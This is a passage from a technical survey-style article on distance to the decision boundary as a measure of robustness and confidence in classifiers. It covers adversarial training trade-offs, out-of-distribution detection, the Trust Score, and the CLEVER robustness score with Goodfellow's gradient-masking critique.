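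*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) shows that the trade-off can vary even within one method. Giving unaltered images more weight in training raised a small network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.08% to 92.77% and its robust accuracy for changes up to 8/255 from 43.45% to 44.85%. In a larger network, it raised accuracy from 94.19% to 94.56% but lowered robust accuracy from 48.27% to 46.63%. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle. The trade-off may not be inevitable for small changes to images, but nobody seems to have found a general way to avoid it.

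### When a distance is too large

Robust accuracy at least depends on the labels, so a model that ignores its inputs can't score arbitrarily high. But the measure assumes that none of the changes to an input alters its true class, which is false if the changes are large enough.

In the bell-curve example, the model with its threshold at 0 has a robust accuracy of 69% for changes up to 0.5, 50% for changes up to 1, and 16% for changes up to 2. The model that refuses everyone stays at 50%, so it scores higher for any change larger than 1. But a change of 2 turns a typical defaulter, at −1, into someone who looks exactly like a typical repayer, at +1. A good model should change its answer here, but doing so lowers its robust accuracy.

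*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes this kind of failure in deep networks. In an invariance-based adversarial example, the input is altered so that its true class changes but the model's answer does not, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist small changes are more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended classifiers.

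Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give a definition that makes it possible to say when a distance is too large. For an input x with true class y, let

ε*(x) = the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true class

If the model's boundary is closer to x than ε*(x), some change to x will change the model's answer but not the true class. If the boundary is farther than that, the model will give the same answer after some change that does alter the true class. Increasing the distance is therefore an improvement only up to ε*(x), and an average can't show how many inputs exceed that limit.

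To find such changes, Tramèr and colleagues took handwritten digits from MNIST and looked for the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations. They used the difference between the two images to guide changes to the original. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. They also altered some images by hand. People labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. When each pixel value could change by up to 0.4, the automated attack succeeded on 37% of images and the manual one on 88%.

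One classifier tested on these images had a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of the MNIST test images, it was certain to keep the original, correct label if no pixel value changed by more than 0.4. It agreed with the human labels on 60% of the automated examples and 12% of the manual ones. People kept the original label on only 12% of the manual examples, so 12% agreement is what we would expect if the classifier kept the original label every time. The guarantee held, but the guaranteed label was no longer correct for many of the altered images.

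This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that the classes in MNIST are far apart. Yang and colleagues measured distances between images in the dataset, whereas Tramèr and colleagues made new images that lie in between. Even by Yang and colleagues' measurements, the closest two training digits from different classes are only 0.737 apart. An image halfway between them is within 0.4 of both, so no classifier can get both digits right and also be robust to changes of 0.4 around each.

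A model could safely ignore all changes up to some size if the distance metric placed every image of a 3 closer to every other 3 than to any 5. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a metric is as hard as solving the classification problem, because with it one could classify any image perfectly by finding its nearest labelled example.

A follow-up, *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), found that the algorithm used in earlier work doesn't label the altered images correctly, and used human labels instead. This criticism doesn't affect the agreement figures of 60% and 12%, which already use human labels. The follow-up also found that training a network on both kinds of adversarial example at the same time can make it fairly robust to both.

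Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which networks could resist large changes. They expect the same problem on harder tasks once networks become robust enough on them. This problem probably doesn't explain the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the usual attack size of 0.031 is too small to turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog.

### Margins and overfitting

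There is also evidence that larger distances can go with better performance on new data. Researchers studying this link usually call a training point's distance from the boundary its margin. The simplest case is a dataset that a straight boundary can separate.

Suppose a bank has records of two defaulters, at x = 0 and x = 1, and two repayers, at x = 3 and x = 4. Any threshold between 1 and 3 classifies all four correctly. A threshold of 2 is safer than one of 1.1 because it has a margin of 1 on each side, while a threshold of 1.1 has a margin of only 0.1 below it and would give a loan to a new defaulter at 1.2. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that for linear classifiers, limiting how quickly the score can change leads to larger margins and better generalisation.

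But the average distance is 1.5 for both thresholds. With the threshold at 2, the four distances are 2, 1, 1 and 2; with the threshold at 1.1, they are 1.1, 0.1, 1.9 and 2.9. The smallest distance differs, and it is useful here because both thresholds classify all the training data correctly.

Even if we use the labels to count the distance as negative whenever the prediction is wrong, the average still doesn't reflect the change in accuracy in the bell-curve example. Moving the threshold from 0 to 10 adds 10 to the signed distance of every defaulter and subtracts 10 from that of every repayer. The average stays at exactly 1, but the accuracy falls from 84% to 50%.

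Overfitting is another reason to expect a link between distance and accuracy, as in CognitiveScale's two-moons example. In *Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off*, Veglianti, Silvestri and colleagues (2025) cite four studies, from 1998 to 2021, as evidence that overfitting shrinks margins, and propose using this shrinkage to measure overfitting. They apply 1,000 random changes, each no larger than ε, to each training point and calculate the share that alter the model's answer, rather than averaging distances.

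For a straight boundary at distance γ and two features, this share is the part of a circle of radius ε that lies beyond the boundary:

share = [arccos(γ/ε) − (γ/ε) · √(1 − (γ/ε)²)] / π

With ε = 4, the share is about 20% for the refused loan applicant, who is at a distance of 2. It would be 44% at a distance of 0.4 and 50% on the boundary, and it is zero beyond a distance of 4. A few very distant inputs therefore can't dominate the result the way they can dominate an average distance.

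Veglianti and colleagues trained a logistic regression model and a small neural network on a dataset about drinking water. As accuracy on the training data rose, the average margin shrank and the share of successful changes grew. They then trained larger networks, with and without dropout, on this dataset and one about air quality. The share of successful changes was consistently higher without dropout, which fits their view that overfitted models have closer counterfactuals.

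However, they plot these results against accuracy on the training data, and detecting overfitting requires accuracy on new data as well. Distances can also shrink during ordinary learning. In the bell-curve example, moving the threshold from 10 back to 0 shortens the average distance from 10 to 1.17 and makes the model better on new applicants too. The logistic regression result suggests that something similar may have happened here, because a logistic regression model's boundary is flat and can't wind around individual points. The comparison with dropout is better evidence, but it also needs test accuracies to show that the networks with closer counterfactuals generalised worse.

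Adversarial training is a clear exception to the link between margins and generalisation. On CIFAR-10, it made Yang and colleagues' network much more stable but widened the gap between training and test accuracy from 6.2 to 16.3 percentage points. They note that this kind of stability does help linear classifiers generalise.

### The same accuracy with different distances

In CERTIFAI's Iris results, three types of model had the same accuracy but very different scores. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (Gemou, Gamba and colleagues, 2026) shows that much the same can happen when a single type of model is trained twice on the same data.

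They used fixed image and text encoders, networks that turn an input into an embedding. They trained a classifier head on top, the final linear layer that turns an embedding into a class. They repeated this with the same embeddings, training data and settings, changing only the head's random starting weights.

To compare the heads, they searched for a counterfactual to each embedding. Each step of the search raises the score of the second most likely class and stays within a fixed distance of the original embedding. The search stops when the predicted class changes or the steps run out. The success rate is the share of embeddings for which the predicted class changes.

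The table covers some of the 23 tested combinations of dataset and encoder. Each figure is the difference between the highest and lowest values among the retrained heads.

| Dataset | Encoder | Range of accuracy | Range of success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | BERT | 0 points | 33 points |
| MNIST | ViT | 1 point | 22 points |
| Film posters with plot summaries | ViT and RoBERTa | 2 points | 59 points |
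| Chest X-rays | ViT | 0 points | 6 points |
| Chest X-rays | DINOv2 | 14 points | 36 points |

The heads' accuracy varied by at most three points in every combination except one of the 23, DINOv2 on chest X-rays. The success rate varied by 22 points in the median combination.

These figures are success rates rather than distances. If the search never missed a boundary within its permitted range t, the success rate would be the share of inputs whose distance to the boundary is less than t, which is 1 − S(t) in the notation used earlier for models A and B. A change of 33 points would then mean that the share of film reviews with a boundary within that range was 33 percentage points higher under one head than under another.

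The search may not be that reliable, though. For a linear head, the length of each step is proportional to the size of the target class's weights. A head with larger weights therefore moves the embedding farther in the same number of steps, even if its boundary is in the same place. This could explain some of the variation in success. But when Gemou and colleagues varied the step size and number of steps, the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, although it was less stable under very restrictive settings.

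Another of their experiments measured distance to the boundary more directly. They varied the weight decay, a training setting that penalises large weights, and estimated each embedding's distance by dividing the gap between the top two scores by how quickly that gap changes as the embedding changes. The average distance shifted while accuracy stayed nearly the same, and heads with a larger average distance had lower success rates. This is the closest the study comes to changing a robustness score without changing accuracy.

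Gemou and colleagues also compared different encoders, this time reporting distances. On MNIST, two encoders with accuracies one point apart had success rates 65 points apart, and their average counterfactual distances differed by 0.23. The distances are harder to interpret than the success rates. Each encoder has its own embedding space, so a distance of 1 may represent a different amount of change in each. The average also includes failed searches, each counted as the distance the search reached, so an input whose boundary is very far away counts as no more than the search's maximum range.

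All these results concern linear heads and distances between embeddings, so distances between the original images or texts may not vary as much. But they suggest that anyone comparing robustness scores could check the comparison by retraining each model several times from different random starting points. If one model's scores vary by as much as the difference between two models, that difference may be due to chance.

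## Inputs unlike the training data

Distances to the boundary can be largest for inputs that look nothing like the training data. Suppose the applicant whom the bank refused, with an income of £30,000 and one year in the job, types an extra zero in the income box. The income becomes £300,000, or 50 units, and the model's score is 0.8 × 50 + 0.6 × 1 − 6.6 = 34. The refusal was at a distance of 2 from the boundary, but this mistaken approval is at a distance of 34, almost nine times as far as the approval of someone with £60,000 and four years in the job. If none of the bank's past borrowers earned more than £100,000, the bank has no evidence about such incomes, and the model's boundary there is just the extension of a straight line.

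An input is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source than the training data. Such an input can still be far from the decision boundary. The simplest example is a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin (b = 0). An input's distance from the boundary is then |w·x|/‖w‖, so multiplying every feature by 10 multiplies the distance by 10, whether or not any training example lies nearby. In a logistic model, this also raises the confidence. If ‖w‖ = 1, an input at a distance of 1 gets a confidence of 0.73, and the same input multiplied by 10 gets 0.99995.

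Subramanya, Srinivas and Babu (2017), in *Confidence Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Density Modelling*, argue that reading distance from a flat boundary as confidence is fundamentally flawed. When they multiplied the pixel values of an ImageNet photograph by 1.3, the softmax confidence of a standard network rose from 0.925 to 0.969. Multiplying by 0.7 instead lowered it to 0.879, though neither change adds evidence about what the photograph shows.

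Their alternative is to fit a bell curve to each class's scores and apply Bayes' rule. It did better than softmax on ImageNet pictures altered to fool the network. After the alteration, softmax confidence rose for 5,795 pictures, while their measure rose for 2,214. But Bayes' rule has the same weakness far from the data. In the bell-curve example with repayers and defaulters, it gave a probability of σ(2x), which approaches 1 as x grows. Bayes' rule uses only the ratio of the two curves' heights. At x = 10 both heights are practically zero, but the repayers' curve is still about 485 million times as high as the defaulters'.

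### Confidence far from the data in deep networks

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU networks, a very common kind of deep network, behave no better, even though their boundaries can bend. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region its scores are linear functions of the input.

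Now take an input x and move away from the origin through 2x, 3x and so on. The regions are convex, so a straight path that leaves one can never return to it. Since there are only finitely many, the path must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From then on, the score of each class k at the point αx is

score of class k = α · (vₖ·x) + aₖ

where vₖ and aₖ are constants for that region. Suppose the scores are 2α for cat, α + 3 for dog and 0.5α + 1 for truck. At α = 1, dog is ahead with a confidence of 0.82. At α = 10 the scores are 20, 13 and 6, and the network's confidence in "cat" is 0.999. Whichever class has the steepest slope wins in the end, and its confidence approaches 1.

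The theorem requires that no two classes have the same slopes vₖ in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a trained network. It holds for almost every direction, excluding those in which two classes tie for the steepest slope. It also requires that inputs can grow without limit, so it does not directly apply to photographs, whose pixel values have a minimum and a maximum.

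The algebra behind the theorem on confidence also applies to distance. In the final region, the gap between the top two scores grows in proportion to α, while the slopes that determine how quickly a step can close the gap stay the same. The sides of the region also move farther away in almost every direction. So the distance to the boundary eventually grows in proportion to α, as it does in the linear model.

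Hein and colleagues tested the theorem by multiplying random noise images by larger and larger numbers until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the permitted range, but when the researchers brought those values back into range, the networks still gave at least 98.7% of the images a confidence above 95%.

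Ordinary photographs from other collections produced a milder result. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 0.95 on its own test images and between 0.74 and 0.80 on four other collections. The lower range is still too high, because most of these pictures show things that belong to none of the network's ten classes.

### Training on noise, and later remedies

Hein and colleagues also tried to lower confidence through training. Half of the images in each training step were noise, and the training penalized high confidence on them. A stronger version, ACET, searches near each noise image for the image on which the classifier is most confident, and applies the penalty there instead.

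ACET lowered the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on worst-case images near random noise from 1.00 to 0.11. On photographs of house numbers, average confidence fell from 0.80 to 0.26. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which look more like the training images, average confidence stayed at 0.76. Accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set hardly changed.

The theorem still applies to a network trained this way. ACET raised the median multiplier for CIFAR-10 from 8.1 to 45.3 but left the CIFAR-100 median at 9.9. Hein and colleagues conclude that only a different architecture can remove the problem, and give radial basis function networks as an example. In these networks, each training example xₗ contributes a term proportional to e^(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²). When an input is far from every training example, all these terms are close to zero, so the K classes have nearly equal scores and each gets a probability of about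 1/K. They wrote that obtaining a similar guarantee for ordinary neural networks was an important open problem.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes ACET together with a confidence threshold, below which an input is treated as an outlier. In *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, Liu and Qin (2024) describe two main areas of research, which are changing how a network learns and adding a detector to an already trained network.

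ReAct, a method for trained networks, caps unusually large features in the embedding. Capping them also means that Hein and colleagues' theorem no longer applies. The theorem requires the classes to have different slopes, but once the features reach their caps, the scores stop changing and every slope is zero. Confidence then can't approach 1, although it may level off at a high value.

### Detectors that look for short distances

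Liu and Qin found that unfamiliar images tend to lie closer to the decision boundaries than familiar ones, so their detector flags the inputs closest to a boundary.

They measure distance between embeddings. If the network puts an embedding z in class p, they estimate its distance to another class c as

|(w_p − w_c)·z + (b_p − b_c)| / ‖w_p − w_c‖

This estimate applies the distance formula for the bank's linear model to the difference between two classes' scores. It never exceeds the true distance, and its relative error in tests was under 1.5%. Computing it added no measurable time to the 0.53 milliseconds the network took to classify an image, whereas a step-by-step search took 992 milliseconds.

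Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance*, keep the structure of this detector but measure the distance to actual counterfactuals. For an embedding z and C classes, their score is

score = (1 / (C − 1)) · Σ_y ‖CF(z, y) − z‖ / ‖z − μ‖

where the sum runs over every class y except the predicted one, CF(z, y) is a counterfactual in class y, and μ is the average embedding of the training data. If an image in a three-class problem is 5 from the training mean and has counterfactuals at distances of 2 and 4, its score is 3/5 = 0.6. The detector treats a low score as a sign that the image is out-of-distribution.

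This score averages over all the other classes, while the boundary distance depends only on the nearest one. Liu and Qin found that their own detector improved as they averaged over more classes.

Stoica and colleagues tried two ways of finding counterfactuals. The simpler one uses the nearest training example that the network puts in the other class. The other, NICE, starts from that example and looks for a closer counterfactual by copying only some of its features into the original input. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four collections of unfamiliar images. Here, an AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one.

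| Training data | Counterfactual distance | Liu and Qin's estimate | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.935 | 0.932 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.971 | 0.820 | 0.793 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.926 | 0.902 | 0.870 |

The CIFAR-10 figure comes from NICE, while the other two in that column come from the nearest training example. With the nearest training example, the CIFAR-10 figure drops to 0.913, so the detector's lead over softmax on CIFAR-10 depends largely on which search method is used.

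Counterfactual distance also doesn't outperform softmax confidence on every collection. When the CIFAR-10 network was tested on Places365, a collection of scenes, the AUROC was 0.868 for counterfactual distance with NICE and 0.889 for softmax confidence. On SSB-hard, the hardest collection for the ImageNet-200 network, the two AUROCs were almost equal. But with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, counterfactual distance accepted 73.6% of the unfamiliar ones and softmax confidence accepted 66.1%.

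Stoica and colleagues attribute the large lead on CIFAR-100 to a more accurate measure of distance, and suggest that having more boundaries to measure may also help. The first explanation seems unlikely, because Liu and Qin's estimate is already very close to the true distance, whereas the nearest training example in another class usually lies some way beyond the boundary. NICE finds closer counterfactuals than the simple search, yet its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was lower, at 0.953. The location of the training examples, as well as that of the boundary, may be helping the detector.

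### Why both findings can be true

Liu and Qin found that the average distance to the decision boundaries rose with distance from the training mean for both familiar and unfamiliar images, as Hein and colleagues' theorem would suggest. But among images equally far from the mean, the familiar ones were farther from the boundaries.

A two-dimensional example with three classes shows how this can happen. The class centres lie 5 units from the training mean and 120° apart, with the boundaries halfway between them. Familiar embeddings cluster around the centres, and unfamiliar ones fall in between. The table gives Liu and Qin's estimate at four positions, followed by the estimate divided by each position's distance from the mean.

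| Position of the embedding | Distance from the mean | Average distance to the boundaries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a class centre | 5 | 4.33 | 0.87 |
| 40° away from that direction | 5 | 3.32 | 0.66 |
| 40° away, but twice as far out | 10 | 6.63 | 0.66 |
| Towards the class centre, but twice as far out | 10 | 8.66 | 0.87 |

Without the division, an unfamiliar embedding 10 from the mean would score 6.63 and look safer than one at a class centre, which would score 4.33. With the division, the score depends only on the embedding's direction from the mean, and the directions of unfamiliar embeddings lie closer to a boundary.

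In Liu and Qin's experiments, though, dividing by the distance from the mean was only a refinement. On four collections of images unfamiliar to an ImageNet network, AUROCs ranged from 0.831 to 0.905 for the average distance to the decision boundaries, and from 0.843 to 0.937 after the division. Distance from the mean was nearly useless alone, with AUROCs from 0.419 to 0.590. The unfamiliar images were therefore not consistently farther from the mean than the familiar ones, so the growth of boundary distance far from the data could cause few detection errors.

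The use of embeddings probably explains much of why unfamiliar images fall near a boundary. Training shapes the embedding's features to separate the known classes, and a photograph of something else may weakly activate the features of several classes. Its embedding would then fall between those classes' clusters, near a boundary. Liu and Qin suggest only that a classifier is likely to be more decisive about familiar images. Stoica and colleagues report that embedding distances separated familiar from unfamiliar images more easily than pixel distances did, so the same pattern may not hold for pixel distances.

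In the last row of the table, an embedding twice as far from the mean as the class centre gets the same score, 0.87, and one a thousand times as far would too. Dividing by the distance from the mean stops such an input from scoring higher than a typical one, but doesn't flag it as unusual.

Using the nearest training example as the counterfactual makes the problem worse. Suppose every training embedding is within 10 of the mean and a new one is 1,000 away. The distance to the nearest training example of any class is then between 990 and 1,010, which gives a score close to 1. CIFAR-10 test images scored only 0.32 on average with this search, so the detector would classify the extreme input as very familiar.

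The benchmarks in both papers are ordinary image collections, so they are a weak test for inputs like Hein and colleagues' enlarged noise. A separate limit on the distance from the training mean would catch the extreme embeddings. The bank could catch the extra zero by checking that the stated income is within the range of its past records.

### The Trust Score

Another way to avoid the problem is to measure distances to the training examples of each class instead of to the boundary. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, propose a Trust Score:

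Trust Score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

Each distance is from the input to the closest training example of the class, excluding a chosen fraction of examples in sparsely populated areas, which may be outliers. A score of 1 means the input is as close to some other class as to the predicted one. A score below 1 is a warning, because another class is closer.

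The model with the misplaced boundary in the first section illustrates the difference. It refuses everyone below x = 2, although the best boundary would be at 0. Suppose its training data contain defaulters at −2 and −1 and repayers at 1 and 2.

| Applicant | Decision | Distance to the boundary | Nearest defaulter | Nearest repayer | Trust Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.5 | Refuse | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
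| x = 2.1 | Approve | 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 31 |
| x = 100 | Approve | 98 | 101 | 98 | 1.03 |

Boundary distance again ranks the first two decisions in the wrong order, but the Trust Score puts the more reliable one first. At x = 100, the distance to the boundary is very large, but the Trust Score is close to 1 because both classes are about equally far away.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, if the classes are reasonably well separated and there is enough data, a high enough Trust Score means the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low enough score means it disagrees. They point out that agreement does not guarantee a correct prediction. If illness or job loss reverses some outcomes at random, even the best possible classifier makes errors that no comparison with training examples could reveal.

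In experiments with neural networks, random forests and logistic regression on five small tabular datasets, the Trust Score was better than the model's own confidence at identifying both correct and incorrect predictions. On a dataset of handwritten digits, its advantage shrank as training raised a network's accuracy.

The results for larger image datasets were weaker. Jiang and colleagues computed the distances from the networks' internal features, but found little or no improvement over confidence on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. They describe the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative. Nearest-neighbour distances are harder to estimate when there are many features, unless the data vary in only a few ways.

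Those tests used images from the same source as the training data. Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, trained a network on MNIST digits and then showed it pictures of clothing. The clothing had significantly lower Trust Scores than the digits, but the network's softmax confidence that a shirt was an eight was often about 99%. Images flagged by a separate outlier test had an average Trust Score of 0.971, compared with 1.319 for the rest. An image far from every class would be expected to score near 1.

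Two of Stoica and colleagues' examples show how the nearest training examples can help a reviewer. They trained a network only on the digits 0 to 5 and gave it an 8, which it labelled as a 3. The closest training example was a 2, so the prediction's Trust Score would be below 1. The network also labelled an unusual 5 as a 0, but the closest training examples were 5s, which would have suggested the correct label to a reviewer.

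### ShiftGuard

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested whether adding an image's distance from the training data to confidence improves on confidence alone for ordinary test images. It used a CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 92.92% and measured how far an image's embedding lies from the average embedding of correctly classified images in the predicted class. A larger distance here is a reason to doubt the prediction, which is the opposite of how people usually read distance from the decision boundary.

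The AUROC for telling correct predictions from errors was 0.923 for softmax confidence and 0.822 for counterfactual distance. Entropy, which measures how widely the network spreads its probability over the classes, did as well as confidence. Gogulapati used logistic regression to combine all three signals, but the AUROC was only 0.881. The 5,000 most trusted predictions included 8 errors when ranked by entropy, 34 when ranked by the combination and 48 when ranked by distance alone.

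The distance carried some information, since it averaged 0.56 for correct predictions and 0.71 for errors. Gogulapati suggests that most of its useful information may overlap with confidence, and that the rest of the measure is mainly noise. The logistic regression learned to estimate the probability of an error, not to rank predictions, so that noise may have changed the order of the most confident ones. The study did not test these explanations.

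Gogulapati also asked how many predictions a user could accept while keeping the error rate below 5%. For each threshold, Gogulapati counted the errors among accepted images in a labelled calibration set and calculated an upper limit for the true error rate. The limits had to hold at once, with 95% confidence, for all 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration-set size. With 1,000 calibration images, the best threshold for entropy accepted 846 images with 15 errors, and the upper limit was 4.03%. On the test set, the same threshold accepted 84.8% of the images, with an error rate of 2.05% among those accepted. The combined score accepted 80.6%, with an error rate of 2.21%, and distance alone accepted 62.0%, with an error rate of 1.65%.

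With 250 calibration images, neither distance alone nor the combination could meet the 5% target, while confidence and entropy could each accept about 71% of the test images. With so few labels, a threshold that accepts no errors must accept at least 171 of the 250 images to meet the target, because a shorter run of correct predictions could too easily be luck. If it accepts one error, it must accept about 220 images. A score will therefore fail if it ranks even a few errors among the most trustworthy predictions.

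Despite its name, *ShiftGuard* includes no corrupted or unfamiliar images, and Gogulapati makes no claim about detecting them. The results come from one dataset, one type of network and one training run, and only 76 errors were available for fitting the combined scores. The distance also treats each class as one cluster and ignores correlations between features. Gogulapati did not test stronger alternatives such as the Trust Score, and says they might give a different result.

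## CLEVER: errors in measuring the distance itself

The distance published for a deep network depends partly on the method used to measure it. Most methods search for a counterfactual. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead designed CLEVER to estimate a distance within which no change to the input can alter the predicted class. CLEVER ranked three ImageNet networks in the same order as CERTIFAI did.

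### How CLEVER works

The method extends the distance formula for the bank's linear model. That formula divides the size of the score by ‖w‖, which is the most the score can change over a step of length 1. A deep network's scores change faster in some places than in others, but the same reasoning works if we divide by the fastest rate.

Let gⱼ(x) be the gap between the score of the predicted class and the score of another class j. Suppose that, within a distance R of x, this gap never changes by more than Lⱼ per unit of distance. Class j then can't overtake the predicted class until the input has moved at least gⱼ(x)/Lⱼ. The score is the smallest of these distances over all the other classes, with a maximum of R:

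CLEVER score = min( R, minⱼ gⱼ(x) / Lⱼ )

For example, suppose a network scores "cat" 2 points above "dog" and 5 points above "truck", and these gaps change by at most 4 and 8 points, respectively, per unit of change in the input. The input must change by at least 2/4 = 0.5 for "dog" to catch up and by at least 5/8 ≈ 0.63 for "truck" to do so. The score is the smaller of the two, 0.5.

The hard part is finding Lⱼ, the largest gradient of the gap anywhere within R. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 pixel values, so nobody can check every nearby image. Weng and colleagues draw 1,024 random points from the region, compute the gradient at each, and keep the largest. They repeat this 500 times. According to extreme value theory, the maxima of large batches tend to follow one of three families of distributions, one of which, the reverse Weibull, has an upper limit. Weng and colleagues fit a reverse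 Weibull to the 500 maxima and use its upper limit as Lⱼ. If the maxima thin out between 3.5 and 3.9, the fitted limit might be 4, even though no sampled gradient was that large.

On each of 11 networks, a statistical test found no significant departure from the reverse Weibull distribution for at least 93% of the images. But the test covers only the sampled gradients. If the gap changes much faster in some small region, all 512,000 random points could fall outside it, and the score would then be too high.

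### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, shows how easily this can happen. Gradient masking is anything that makes a network's gradients useless for finding small changes that fool it, whether or not anyone intended it. In his example, a function in front of an ordinary network rounds every pixel value up to the next of 255 steps:

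h(x) = ceil(255x) / 255

The rounding hardly affects how the network classifies images, so the network is about as easy to fool as before. But a staircase is flat except at its jumps, so the gradients at random points are all zero, and CLEVER's estimate is the same as if the network's scores never changed.

The same thing can happen to the bank's model. Suppose the software rounds each feature up to the next hundredth of a unit before calculating the score. The refused applicant is still about 2 from the boundary, but every sampled gradient is zero. Dividing the gap by the gradient then gives infinity, so CLEVER returns the maximum, R, which was 5 in Weng and colleagues' experiments.

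CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow also gives a version in which each jump is a very steep ramp. Suppose the ramps in the bank's model take up a billionth of each step. A sample of 512,000 random applicants then has about one chance in a thousand of including anyone on a ramp. The true maximum rate is about a billion points per unit, so the theory guarantees only that the distance is at least two billionths of a unit. The actual distance is about 2, but CLEVER would almost always report 5.

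Goodfellow adds that ordinary rounding in a computer can have the same effect. For example, the logistic function σ(z) has slope σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). In single-precision arithmetic σ(20) rounds to exactly 1, so the computed slope is zero. CLEVER doesn't detect such failures, and Goodfellow points out that it only estimates a bound, so a user who gets a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the measurement went wrong.

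### The reply

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, reply that the score is for people who know how their network processes its inputs. These people can apply the rounding when they run the network but ignore it when they compute the gradients, because h(x) is nearly equal to x. In the bank's model, this restores the gradient (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1, and CLEVER again gives a distance of about 2.

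The test used a 121-layer network and 100 ImageNet images, leaving out any that the network misclassified. The average score for a change to the runner-up class was 0.142 without rounding, 0.102 with each colour reduced from 8 bits to 3, and 0.115 with JPEG compression. Both changes hide the gradients, but neither made the network look more robust.

Weng and colleagues also point out that CLEVER uses the scores before the softmax step, so a confidence close to 100% doesn't flatten its gradients. This answers the point about rounding only for the last layer, since units in earlier layers can still saturate. Weng and colleagues add that when many random points are sampled, some will probably fall outside any small area where the gradients are masked.

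The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if the user knows what is hiding the gradients and can remove it. The reply shows how to do this for a known transformation, but not how to detect an unknown one, and the result is still an estimate.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and estimates

A search gives an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. If it finds a counterfactual at 2.6, the boundary is at most 2.6 away. A formal certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no change up to a certain size alters the predicted class. If a certificate covers every change up to 1.5, the boundary is between 1.5 and 2.6 away. Certificates can take a long time to compute. In 2018, Weng and colleagues noted that exact verification of a network with a few hundred neurons could take hours for a single input.

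CLEVER's estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true distance, because it can be too low or too high. Suppose the gap is 2 and changes by at most 4 per unit of distance, but closes at only 2 per unit along the shortest path to the boundary. The true distance is then 1. If CLEVER estimates the maximum rate correctly, it reports 2/4 = 0.5, a valid lower bound. But if its samples miss the steepest places and it estimates a maximum rate of 1.5, it reports 2/1.5 ≈ 1.33, which is too high.

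Some of CLEVER's scores for ordinary networks are too high, because they exceed the distance to a known counterfactual, which a true lower bound can never do. Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER's scores with the Euclidean distances found by the Carlini–Wagner search. On Inception-v3, CLEVER's score was larger for 15% to 25% of the images, depending on the target class, though they report that the excess was fairly small. On MobileNet and ResNet-50, it was larger for at most 4% of the images.

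The two methods can also rank networks differently. These are the average distances when the target class was chosen at random:

| Network | CLEVER | Carlini–Wagner search |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.466 | 0.595 |
| MobileNet | 0.439 | 0.603 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.299 | 0.647 |

Inception-v3 is the most robust of the three networks according to CLEVER and the least robust according to the search. With only 100 images per network, the small differences in the last column could be due to chance. But even if every CLEVER score were a true lower bound, we couldn't rank the networks from this table. ResNet-50's true average distance could be anywhere between 0.299 and 0.647, which contains the range for Inception-v3. We could be sure that one network has a larger average distance than another only if its lower bound exceeded the other's upper bound.

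### Weaker searches give higher scores

Weng and colleagues also tested the Inception-v3 images in the table with I-FGSM, a search that repeatedly moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount. It found an average Euclidean distance of 2.261, almost four times the Carlini–Wagner figure. I-FGSM is meant for a different metric, the largest change to any pixel value, and by that metric it did better, averaging 0.012 compared with 0.021 for Carlini–Wagner.

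Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, tested 102 implementations of such searches on nine image networks. Each had a budget of 2,000 queries per image, where a query is one pass through the network, either forwards to get the scores or backwards to get the gradients. For each image, they took the shortest distance that any of the searches had found and used it as the best available estimate. They then measured how close each search came to these best distances:

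optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

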